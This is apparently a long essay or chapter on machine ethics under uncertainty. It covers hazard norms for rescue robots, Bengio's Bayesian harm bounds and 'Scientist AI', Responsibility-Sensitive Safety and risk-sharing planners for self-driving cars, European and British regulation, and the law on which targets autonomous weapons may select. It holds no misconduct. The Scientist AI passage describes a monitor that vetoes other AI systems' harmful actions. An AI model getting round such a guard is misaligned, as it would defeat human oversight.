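The three designs that avoid hazards never broke the norm. The dutiful design stops for another victim only if it can still reach its assigned victim in time. It rescued an average of 1.54 people per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic design. When crossing a hazard also took extra time, the deontic design rescued 81.3% of its assigned victims and the amoral design only 72.6%, because the direct route was now slower.

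These results are a good reason to treat a promise to one person as a separate constraint. They are weaker evidence about constraints that protect people from the machine, because the norm forbids the vehicle to enter dangerous ground, and entering it harms nobody else in this simulation. Obeying the norm also leads to more deaths. Without the time penalty, the deontic vehicle failed to rescue 18.9% of assigned victims whom the amoral one saved. None of these victims had a claim that the vehicle stay out of hazard zones, and most were probably lying inside one, since the zones cover up to 80 of the 400 cells, or 20%.

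The description of the experiment also doesn't include any sensor error. The vehicle works from the correct positions of the victims and hazards, so the perfect record of the three designs shows that the software applied its rule, as engineers would expect. Suppose each cell the vehicle entered had an independent 1% chance of being a hazard that it had mistaken for safe ground. With the same rule and 40 moves per mission, it would break the norm at least once in about a third of its missions.

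### When the model of the world may be wrong

Chance constraints and learning algorithms both calculate risk from a single model, so if that model is wrong, the calculated risk is wrong too. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) look for a limit on the probability of harm that holds even though nobody knows which of many models is true.

Suppose a car's software has two models of shapes like the one ahead. The first has a 98% probability given the data so far, and under it driving on has a 0.01% chance of killing someone. The second has a 2% probability, and under it the chance is 40%. The weighted average is about 0.8%, so a planner that used the average would drive on under a cap of 1%. But the true risk is 0.01% if the first model is right and 40% if the second is.

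Bengio and colleagues recommend looking for a model that is both cautious and plausible. In one version, the software multiplies each model's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and selects the model with the largest product. Here the products are about 0.0001 and 0.008, so the software selects the second model, treats the risk as 40% and rejects the action. They prove that if the candidates include the true model and there are enough independent observations, the selected model's prediction of harm will be at least as high as the true model's.

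Another version covers data that are not independent. If the true model starts with a probability of w, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. So the software can use the highest risk predicted by any model whose probability is still at least δ × w as an upper limit on the true risk. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this limit holds at every step. If w is 10% and δ is 1%, the software has to consider every model with a probability of 0.1% or more.

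This method can make the car too cautious. A model with a probability of only 0.2% would block every action, including braking, if it predicted disaster whatever the car did. The designers also have to choose w without knowing which model is true, and the guarantee no longer holds if none of the candidate models is true. For example, a car with models only of people, animals and rubbish has no true model of a man in a carnival costume unless one of those models happens to cover him.

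In 2025 Bengio and colleagues built on this idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own and could estimate the probability that another system's action would cause harm. The other system could act only if the estimate was low enough. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop Scientist AI. The proposal resembles Arkin's governor but replaces the logical test with a probability, so its reliability would depend on how accurate the estimate was.

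### What a proof or a test establishes

All these guarantees have the same form: if the world fits the model, the machine breaks the constraint with a probability of at most Δ. Let ε be the probability that the world does not fit. Then

Pr(breach) ≤ Δ + ε

Suppose engineers prove that Δ is one in a billion per trip, but something outside the model happens on one trip in 10,000. If only one in 1,000 of those trips ends in a breach, that adds one breach per ten million trips, 100 times as many as the proof allows. Reducing Δ further would make almost no difference. The engineers would do better to have the car check for signs that the model no longer fits, such as conflicting camera and radar readings, and slow down when it finds them.

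Proofs in the logics of "ought" are conditional in the same way. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen show that their 2019 system is sound and complete, which means that its rules derive all and only the formulas that hold in every model of the relevant kind. A computer could use such a system to check that a car's rules require it to brake whenever certain premises are true, but not to check whether a premise such as "there is a person in the road" is true.

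Simulated tests usually share the model's assumptions, because engineers build the simulated world from what they already expect. Road tests sample the real world, but only the places, weather and people that the cars happen to encounter. So a planner can have a valid proof that it never accepts an estimated risk above 0.1%, pass a million simulated trips, and still drive over a man in a dark raincoat because the classifier put the probability that he was a person at one in ten million.

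## Self-driving cars: safe distance, duty of care and shared risk

Every proof that a planner is safe depends on assumptions about how other people will behave. A driver following another car on a motorway assumes that it won't stop dead, and she could not drive if she assumed nothing. A specification of what a self-driving car owes other road users must therefore set out which assumptions the car may make and who bears the risk when one is false.

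### A safe distance behind the car in front

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a specification developed at the car-technology company Mobileye. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. The car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must give way to someone who wrongly takes its right of way, be careful where it can't see far, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. Researchers still build on these rules, for example in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

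The rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum following distance,

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum is zero.

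Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 and B is 8. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

In the worst case, the rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance d is the difference, 40.4 metres. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that no collisions occur along the direction of travel.

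The proof depends on B. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need the full 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think traffic could not flow normally on that assumption. They want regulators to set values like B, because these determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that kept exactly 40.4 metres hits it at about 6.3 metres a second, but under RSS the rear car has done nothing wrong.

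A sensor error can lead to almost the same crash but a different verdict. If the sensors overstate the front car's speed by 2 metres a second, the formula gives a safe distance of 35.1 metres. A car that keeps this distance complies with the rule by its evidence, but by the facts it is 5.3 metres too close. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², as the rule assumes it might, the rear car hits it at about 6.5 metres a second. RSS defines a safe distance by the real speeds, so it is a fact-relative rule, though a car can only follow it by using its measurements.

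Engineers can allow for this with a chance constraint, as they do for a pedestrian's uncertain position. If the error in the front car's speed is normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre a second, a 0.1% cap means planning for 16.9 when the car measures 20, and the following distance rises to 47.5 metres. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adds a margin to the RSS distance,

Δ = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

where v is the car's speed, o measures how well it can see ahead, from 0 to 1, and the designers choose the other values. With d₀ at 2 metres, τ at 0.5 seconds, α at 1 and visibility at 0.5, the margin at 20 metres a second is 6 metres, enough to cover the missing 5.3. But the system must recognise that it is seeing badly. A car that overlooks the fog as well as the speed error adds no margin.

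### Who is responsible under the rules

RSS also assigns responsibility for a collision to anyone who failed to respond as its rules require. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the scheme in a logic of duties, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light as a car approaches the crossing on green. The car is permitted to keep its normal speed. If she steps out while it can still stop, it must brake, but if she steps out later and it hits her, it is not responsible.

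RSS treats a child hidden behind a parked car similarly: the car is allowed to assume that the child won't run out into its path. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that a child who does run out has lost any right. Being responsible for a collision in the RSS sense means having broken a traffic convention, and it takes much more than that to become liable to be killed. The rule is also justified only where a child is unlikely to run out. Outside a school at the end of the day, the assumption is a poor one, whatever the convention.

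*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS assigns responsibility badly when a vehicle departs from the prescribed response and another road user benefits. A driver who brakes late to let a skidding motorcyclist pass breaks a rule but gives the motorcyclist no grounds for complaint.

### Missed dangers and ghosts

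Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two dangerous sensing mistakes: treating a dangerous situation as safe (a safety-critical miss) and treating a safe situation as dangerous (a safety-critical "ghost"). A ghost may make the car brake hard at high speed with another car close behind. They want fewer than one accident that is the car's own fault per billion hours of driving, compared with about one fatal accident per million hours for human drivers in the United States. To check such a figure directly, engineers would need recordings of more than a billion hours of driving, as many hours as 3.3 million Americans drive in a year.

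They propose to build three sensing systems on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes each kind of mistake with a probability of at most p, the majority makes one with a probability of at most

6cp²

where c measures how far the systems' mistakes coincide, and is 1 if they are independent. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the limit is 0.6 per billion, which meets the target. Engineers would then need only about 100,000 hours of recordings to test each system separately.

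The saving depends on c. The camera and lidar in the earlier example, which both fail in fog, missed the same person 50 times as often as independent sensors would. With c at 50, the limit rises to 30 per billion, 30 times the target. The test drives would not reveal this, because even then two particular systems would fail together only about once in 200 million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that fog makes a camera miss objects but makes a lidar report ghosts, so their mistakes differ in kind. They add that a sensor that reports danger in fog will make the car slow down, and a ghost is less dangerous at low speed. This is a sensible design argument, but it can't replace measuring c for every other condition that might affect two systems at once.

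A majority vote also discards evidence. If one system detects a man in a dark raincoat and the other two miss him, the car drives on, however clear the one detection was. Braking whenever any system detects danger would save him, but it could produce up to three times as many ghosts as a single system. The vote gives misses and ghosts equal weight, although braking for nothing is usually far less harmful than running someone over.

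### The legal duty of care as a design rule

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) starts from American traffic law as a whole. The group, which includes the engineer J. Christian Gerdes, sees the law as a social contract that already defines what drivers owe each other. For the car, the contract reduces to the following instructions.

1. Keep the duty of care to every road user, and never breach the duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
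2. Break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would do more harm, and breaking it breaches no duty to anybody else.
3. Otherwise obey every explicit traffic rule.
4. Where a rule calls for judgement, keep traffic moving as long as the risk is reasonable.

To make this computable, D'Amato and colleagues draw two safety boundaries around the car. The outer one marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care for the current speed and surface. A collision is imminent if the planner predicts that something will cross the inner one, which can include a buffer for uncertain positions. If the sensors fail while the planner is predicting a collision, the car must act as if the hazard is still there.

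If a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, the car may cross the double yellow line to avoid her, provided the oncoming lane is empty. If another car is coming and swerving would bring the two cars too close together, it must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it may hit the pedestrian. This instruction is a constraint in the full sense, and D'Amato and colleagues support it by appealing to Judith Jarvis Thomson and to Ronald Dworkin's slogan that rights trump utility.

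The first instruction is also very strict about small intrusions. Suppose the swerve would take the car ten centimetres inside the oncoming driver's margin, with one chance in 10,000 of touching her car, while braking in lane has a 50% chance of killing the pedestrian. The instruction still forbids the swerve. But a margin matters only because it protects the driver from risk, and she can hardly claim the last ten centimetres when the pedestrian's risk is so much greater. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly large margin could rule out good evasive manoeuvres, and they consider the RSS distance longer than the law requires. But a smaller margin would only make such cases rarer, and the instruction would still forbid the swerve when one occurred.

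The law combines the fact and evidence standards. A driver who broke a traffic rule to avoid harm can plead necessity. D'Amato and colleagues report that Florida's jury instructions require both that the driver "reasonably believed" there was a danger and that the threatened harm was real. A car that crosses the line to avoid an obstacle that isn't there might meet the first condition but not the second. Its planner can apply only the first, and D'Amato and colleagues' own wording refers to what the system *predicts*. Florida also denies the defence to anyone who intentionally caused the danger. They sensibly treat this exclusion as a matter for the court, since a car that helped to create an emergency should still avoid the pedestrian.

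### Why certain outcomes mislead

Many discussions of self-driving cars use a version of the trolley problem in which the car must hit either five people or one, and everyone it hits will die. Such cases can test whether a principle permits killing one person to save others, but they leave out most of what a planner has to decide. D'Amato and colleagues point out that no car can reliably predict the result of a collision several seconds ahead. The car's sensors may also fail to establish whether the five people are there.

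Suppose there is a 10% chance that five people are in the road, and a 90% chance that the car's classifier has mistaken a life-sized advertisement on a parked van for people. Driving on would kill all five if they are there, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5. Swerving would certainly kill a cyclist whom the car has clearly detected, so the expected number is 1. Even someone who only wants to minimise deaths should reject the swerve, although she would accept it if the five were certainly there. Braking, which the trolley problem usually excludes, may be better than either.

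Ethical choices arise in routine driving too, although the cases that assume certainty suggest they arise only in emergencies. A car that moves half a metre left to give a cyclist more room, for example, also moves half a metre closer to oncoming traffic. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts repeatedly stressed reducing risk in routine manoeuvres such as overtaking and merging.

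Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested where people want a self-driving car to position itself in such ordinary traffic. Each person in a representative sample of Germans saw one of 29 situations, with the car between two other road users, and chose its position on a scale of 99 steps. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest total chance of an accident.

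On average, participants moved the car away from the middle, towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, and moved it further as the imbalance grew. Changing the passengers from one on each side to five on one side and one on the other shifted an empty car by about nine steps. When participants imagined themselves inside the car, the shift was about eight steps, which was not a statistically significant difference. They were therefore willing to accept a higher risk for themselves to protect a larger group, whereas earlier surveys in which deaths were certain had found that people prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers whatever happens to others.

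Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is midway between a car on its left carrying one person and a car on its right carrying five. It has a one in a billion chance of hitting each car, and a collision would kill everyone in both vehicles. The expected toll is 2 + 6 = 8 deaths per billion encounters. Moving left might raise the chance of hitting the car on the left to 1.5 in a billion and reduce the chance of hitting the car on the right to 0.67 in a billion. The total chance of an accident would rise by about 8%, but the expected toll would fall to 3 + 4 = 7 deaths per billion encounters.

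The experiment is limited because nobody faced any real danger. Its final sample may also be less representative than the original one, since only 1,807 of 4,104 respondents answered both control questions correctly and could take part. Simple misunderstanding is unlikely, though, because 50 of 57 people in a follow-up correctly identified the picture with the lowest chance of an accident. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on such judgements to build a kind of consensus. But the lone driver never agreed to the extra risk, and he may still have a complaint even if a majority is willing to impose it on him.

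### Planners that limit and share risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) presents a planner that distributes risk openly. For every candidate path, the planner estimates each road user's risk as the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, angle, point of impact and whether the person is enclosed in a vehicle, but not the person's age or sex. The planner then applies five principles.

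- **Maximum acceptable risk.** It rejects any path above a fixed limit if another path stays below it. If none does, it ignores speed and comfort and considers only risk.
- **Overall risk.** It prefers a lower average risk.
- **Equality.** It prefers smaller differences between people's risks.
- **Protection of the worst-off.** It tries to reduce the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability.
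- **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to risks that fall on people who caused them, for example by breaking traffic rules.

The last four form a weighted sum. Suppose only overall risk and equality count, with equal weights. If one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a cyclist a risk of 7 in 100,000, the average is 4 and the difference is 6, so the sum is 10. A second path gives them risks of 4 and 5, so the sum is 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. The planner picks the second path because its sum is lower. The total risk is slightly higher, but the cyclist's risk is lower and the two risks are much more equal.

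However, a third path that gives both of them a risk of 7 totals only 7 + 0, so the planner also prefers it to the first. The third path is worse for the passenger than the first and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Engineers could avoid it by first deleting any path that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody.

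The responsibility principle is a graded version of liability to harm. If a pedestrian who crosses illegally has a responsibility score of 0.5, the planner counts only half her risk in the average. It keeps the score below 1, so it always gives her life some weight. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker, and a planner can rarely tell them apart. Almost nobody in the road is liable to be run over, so discouraging people from stepping in front of cars is not enough to justify the discount.

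Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, their planner left the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. The simulated accidents showed broadly the same pattern, but there were few of them, and the total harm to all other road users combined was similar under both planners. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. In early 2023, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to try the software on real streets.

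The simulations also included uncertainty about where people would go, but not about whether they were there. If the sensors miss a person, the planner can't share risk fairly with them, whatever weights it uses.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, also object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have both vehicles' exact positions when the other driver does not. They built a planner that also estimates how uncertain others are about what the car will do, and tested it in 683 scenarios. Balancing all perspectives reduced other road users' risk by 8.4 to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7%, compared with considering only the car's perspective. Considering only other people's perspectives gave the worst overall result, because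 it placed so much risk on the car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and their simulated traffic did not react either, so the percentages may not carry over to real roads. Accounting for that uncertainty is still useful, because what another driver doesn't know affects what he is likely to do, even though it gives him no right to feel safe. When a self-driving car detects that a driver can't see it, it should plan for him to move.

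### The German bar on offsetting victims

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. For unavoidable accidents, the rules prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and offsetting victims against one another. The commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A 2021 German law made the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics binding on driverless vehicles.

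That ban is easy to apply under uncertainty, because engineers can leave age and sex out of the harm estimate whether or not the harm is certain. The bar on offsetting is harder to apply when each option carries only a probability of harm. It can't sensibly cover every trade between one person's risk and another's, or be limited to deaths that are certain. Both versions fail for the same reasons as the rules that forbade any risk or only breaches that were certain.

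The lane position that reduced the expected toll from 8 to 7 lies between these extremes. Over a billion encounters, it would lead to 0.5 more deaths among lone drivers and about 0.17 more among the car's own passengers, but prevent about 1.7 deaths in full cars. The engineers who choose the policy know this, but they don't know who will die. The commission's allowance for general programming seems to cover the policy, and most people would gain from it, provided they travel sometimes alone and sometimes in company. Someone who always drives alone would only lose. Hansson's test is whether a system of risks works to each person's advantage, so to pass it the cars must give this driver some other benefit, such as fewer collisions overall.

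The bar can still work as a limit on what the car may do to one person. An increase from 1 to 1.5 in a billion is a small change in a risk that all drivers share. A swerve that gives a cyclist a 20% chance of dying, to spare five others the same chance, sacrifices her safety for theirs. A cap on the risk that the car may shift onto any individual would permit the small increase and forbid the swerve. The commission gave no figure for such a cap, and its rule offers no way to derive one.

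### What regulators require before deployment

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make roads safer. When the government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025, it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

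The second aim, safer roads, concerns only outcomes. The first refers to a standard of conduct, that of the careful and competent driver, but it requires an equal level of safety, which regulators could measure by outcomes. A fleet could meet the second aim but not the first. If average drivers cause four deaths per billion kilometres and careful ones cause two, a fleet that causes three makes the roads safer but is less safe than careful drivers. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, which applies a risk threshold to conduct.

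The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also combines an outcome standard with rules of conduct. Manufacturers must show that there is no unreasonable risk, and the regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. This limit is ten times stricter than the figure for human drivers that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give, and 100 times looser than their target. The software may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside.

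A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to be 95% confident of meeting the EU's indicative figure. Few could collect that much data before selling a car, so approval has to rest largely on simulations, track tests and audits, and therefore on judgements about how the car behaves. For example, UN Regulation 157, which the EU applies to automated lane-keeping systems, requires that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

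A careful human driver might also have failed to see the man in the dark raincoat, so a standard based on careful human driving could excuse a death that a thermal camera would have prevented. A standard based on total deaths would count his, but the fleet might still meet it.

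## Autonomous weapons: telling who may be attacked

The makers of a self-driving car owe care to everyone on the road, because almost nobody there has forfeited the right not to be run over. Armies, by contrast, use autonomous weapons to kill people and destroy things, so the software needs a rule for which people and things it may attack. The law of armed conflict already has such a rule, written for humans who are often unsure of what they see. Anyone who specifies an autonomous weapon has to translate that rule into software and then ask whether a weapon that follows it could still wrong people.

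### What the law requires before an attack

The main treaty on who may be attacked is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct their attacks accordingly. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside certain categories of fighter. Under article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may not be attacked once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

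Article 50 of the treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether she is one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four steps.

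1. Gather information about the target and its surroundings.
2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Decide whether the target belongs to a category that the law allows the attacker to strike.
4. Confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one that the first three steps were about.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared the first drafts of the treaty, proposed requiring attackers to *ensure* that every target was military. States rejected this as unrealistic and instead required attackers to do what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. A commander who takes every feasible step and still destroys a school has therefore not breached this duty.

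This is largely an evidence-relative standard. In the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, international judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. Lawyers often express the same idea by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. The attacker's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere. In an earlier case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges rejected a claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, since no credible intelligence supported it.

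The relevant evidence includes what the attacker could have found out. When Britain ratified the treaty, it referred to information from all sources "reasonably available" at the time. When commanders decide how much further to look, they may consider the danger to their own forces and other demands on scarce surveillance aircraft. The danger is a weaker reason to stop looking when the weapon is unmanned, because it can fly lower for a clearer view without risking a pilot's life.

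Whether a man is a civilian still depends on the facts of what he is and does, whatever anyone has reason to believe about him. The evidence determines whether his attackers broke their duty to verify. Whether their state is responsible for a reasonable mistake is a separate question.

### How much doubt is too much

The treaty does not specify how certain an attacker must be, and Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, finds no clear rule in customary law either. Sari reports that the ICRC's commentary and national positions differ widely.

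| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt requires more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

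Critics reject the ICRC's version because intelligence in war is rarely complete, so slight doubt almost always remains. The American wording comes closest to a belief-relative standard.

Sari thinks looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the danger of misidentifying the target. Sari finds the same intuition in earlier writers, including the legal philosopher Adil Ahmad Haque. The idea resembles the rule that gives each breach a finite weight. If wrongly killing a civilian counts as 100 lives, an attack that would save two people may go ahead only if the chance that the target is a civilian is below 2%, and an attack that would save 20 only if it is below 20%. But the same formula would permit an attack that saved 60 people when the target was 59% likely to be a civilian. A sliding scale therefore also needs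 a ceiling on that probability, which Norway's standard would put at 50%.

Human commanders can decide they are sure enough to attack without saying how sure they are. Vestner argues that software removes this freedom, because somebody has to program the level of certainty at which the weapon may fire. An army might choose 80%, and could vary the figure with the type of target or the likely harm to bystanders. Vestner considers anything below 50% indefensible, since the doubt would then outweigh the certainty. He expects the effects to spread to human decisions, as officers get used to working with the software's figures and allied armies agree on common ones. The law would then be interpreted in more numerical terms without any change to its wording.

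Some legal concepts, such as direct participation in hostilities, may change more than others. On the ICRC's controversial interpretation, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if her act is sufficiently harmful, causes the harm directly and has a "belligerent nexus", a connection to the conflict that depends heavily on her apparent intentions. Sensors cannot detect intentions, so Vestner expects armies to infer them from behaviour, much as they do in "signature strikes", which target unidentified people whose activities fit a profile. A man who digs beside a road at night may then count as a bomb-layer because his behaviour fits the profile, even if he is mending a pipe.

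If the required certainty is a fixed number, outsiders can test whether a weapon meets it, and it does not change when soldiers are tired or angry. The software will have some effective threshold anyway, so it is better for the responsible officers to know it. But a single number is badly suited to both trivial and vital targets, and attacking at the minimum certainty can easily become routine. If every attack on a person went ahead at exactly 80% certainty, about 20 of every 100 people attacked would be civilians, although each attack complied with the rule.

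The number is also useful only if the probability it applies to is accurate, and in a town with few fighters the software's flags may be right far less often than its tests suggest. An army could sensibly set a formula that demands more certainty when less is at stake, limit the doubt allowed whatever the military advantage, and require local evidence for the probabilities.

### When the weapon finds its own target

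The threshold leaves open who has to verify the target, and when. Sari emphasises that the duty to verify concerns the particular person or object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that the vehicle ahead is one and not a lorry.

To illustrate the problem, Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, dives at a match, and abandons the attack if the radar switches off. The operator has decided in advance that these radars are lawful targets, but the weapon gathers the information in flight and selects the particular radar. Sari also imagines using the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, to search for several types of military vehicle. More could go wrong in this case, because the signal that identifies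 a hostile radar is also what makes it a military objective, whereas the shape of a vehicle is only a clue to what it is.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make them when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out in its area and period of operation. Sari replies that the operator cannot verify a specific target before the weapon has found one. He concludes that a machine may do some of the verifying, because otherwise no weapon that selects its own targets could ever be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim. On this view, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level applies the presumption of civilian status. People must still verify targets themselves where this is feasible and they would do it better than the machine, other things being equal.

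The ICRC has a partial answer. If an operator has good evidence that only enemy warships will be in a stretch of sea for the next hour, she knows enough about anything the weapon could select there. That is a reason to restrict such weapons by area, duration and type of target, as the ICRC recommends. The answer gets weaker as the area and duration increase.

The cut-off in Sari's argument about the presumption implements the law only if the confidence score matches the doubt that a reasonable commander would have on the same evidence, and a badly trained classifier's score may not match it.

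Another rule forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether an attack breaks this rule also depends on where the target is and who is near it, so Sari thinks nobody can fully apply the rule before the weapon has chosen a target. An army could have the weapon send its data back to a person, program it to make the comparison itself, or program it to break off whenever civilians or their property are at risk. The last option is the most cautious, but it would make the weapon useless in most towns.

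### Reliability in a particular place and with particular users

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that the question of whether a weapon is reliable enough has no general answer, even for a rifle. A rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often for a marine who keeps its breech clean than for a novice. A sandstorm can also make a system unreliable within an hour.

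Users also matter because a weapon must be predictable to be reliable, and predictability depends on who is making the prediction. A dog's owner, for example, may easily predict behaviour that baffles a stranger. Wood therefore recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, rather than comparing machines with people. The users of an autonomous weapon include the technicians who maintain it and its software, and the crew who have to notice when the enemy is jamming it.

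This is a good objection to blanket claims that such weapons are or are not accurate enough to use. It also makes approval harder, since a test by the manufacturer's best engineers is a poor guide to what will happen when a frightened conscript launches the weapon in fog. Regulators would need results from the soldiers who will use it, in places like those where they will use it. They would also need some assurance that the weapon will stop if conditions change from those its operator checked, as they may when it searches for hours.

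### Lawful targets who keep their rights

A weapon that never made a legal mistake could still kill people who have kept their right to life, because law and morality differ on who may be killed. The law allows each side to attack the other's combatants, whichever side is in the right. Moral liability depends on responsibility for an unjust threat. Revisionist just war theorists, such as Jeff McMahan, therefore conclude that a soldier who justly defends her country against an invasion is not liable to be killed, although the invaders may lawfully shoot her. A newspaper owner who campaigned for the invasion may be more responsible for it than a conscript is, yet the law protects only the owner from attack.

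The gap between being an enemy soldier and being morally liable to attack limits what better sensors can achieve. Suppose software gives a 95% probability that a man is an enemy soldier, and 60% of enemy soldiers are morally liable to attack. If civilians are never liable, the chance that he is liable is 0.95 × 0.6 = 57%. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 60%.

The law ignores the justice of each side's cause for good reasons. Soldiers on both sides usually think they are in the right, so a rule that protected only just combatants would protect hardly anyone in practice. Uniforms are also much easier to recognise than moral responsibility. An engineer should therefore program the legal categories as a minimum and not try to automate the judgment of whether the war is just. But the people who decide whether to launch the weapon can make that judgment, and they cannot justify killing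 someone merely by showing that the software classified him correctly.

### An acceptable rate of mistakes

Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that autonomous weapons could be permissible even if they sometimes kill the wrong people. Other defenders had mostly argued that such weapons would save lives overall, but Simpson and Müller assume that people have rights which a gain in total welfare cannot override.

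Simpson and Müller start with ordinary engineering. A bridge has to withstand certain loads and floods, but not every conceivable flood. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources needed elsewhere. They call the required reliability the *tolerance level*. Sometimes only a large number of cases can show whether a product meets it. For example, if a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations can't show whether the drug meets that limit.

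A weapon's tolerance level might allow it to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If the level was justified, the engineers met it and the soldiers used the weapon properly, nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants it still killed. Simpson and Müller think these killings could infringe the victims' rights without violating them, meaning the breach would be justified, though somebody might still owe compensation.

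Simpson and Müller then consider whether any such allowance would be unfair. A country that sends robots protects its own soldiers, while enemy civilians face a new risk they never agreed to. They compare four ways to protect 20 million people, each of whom would otherwise have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
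| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

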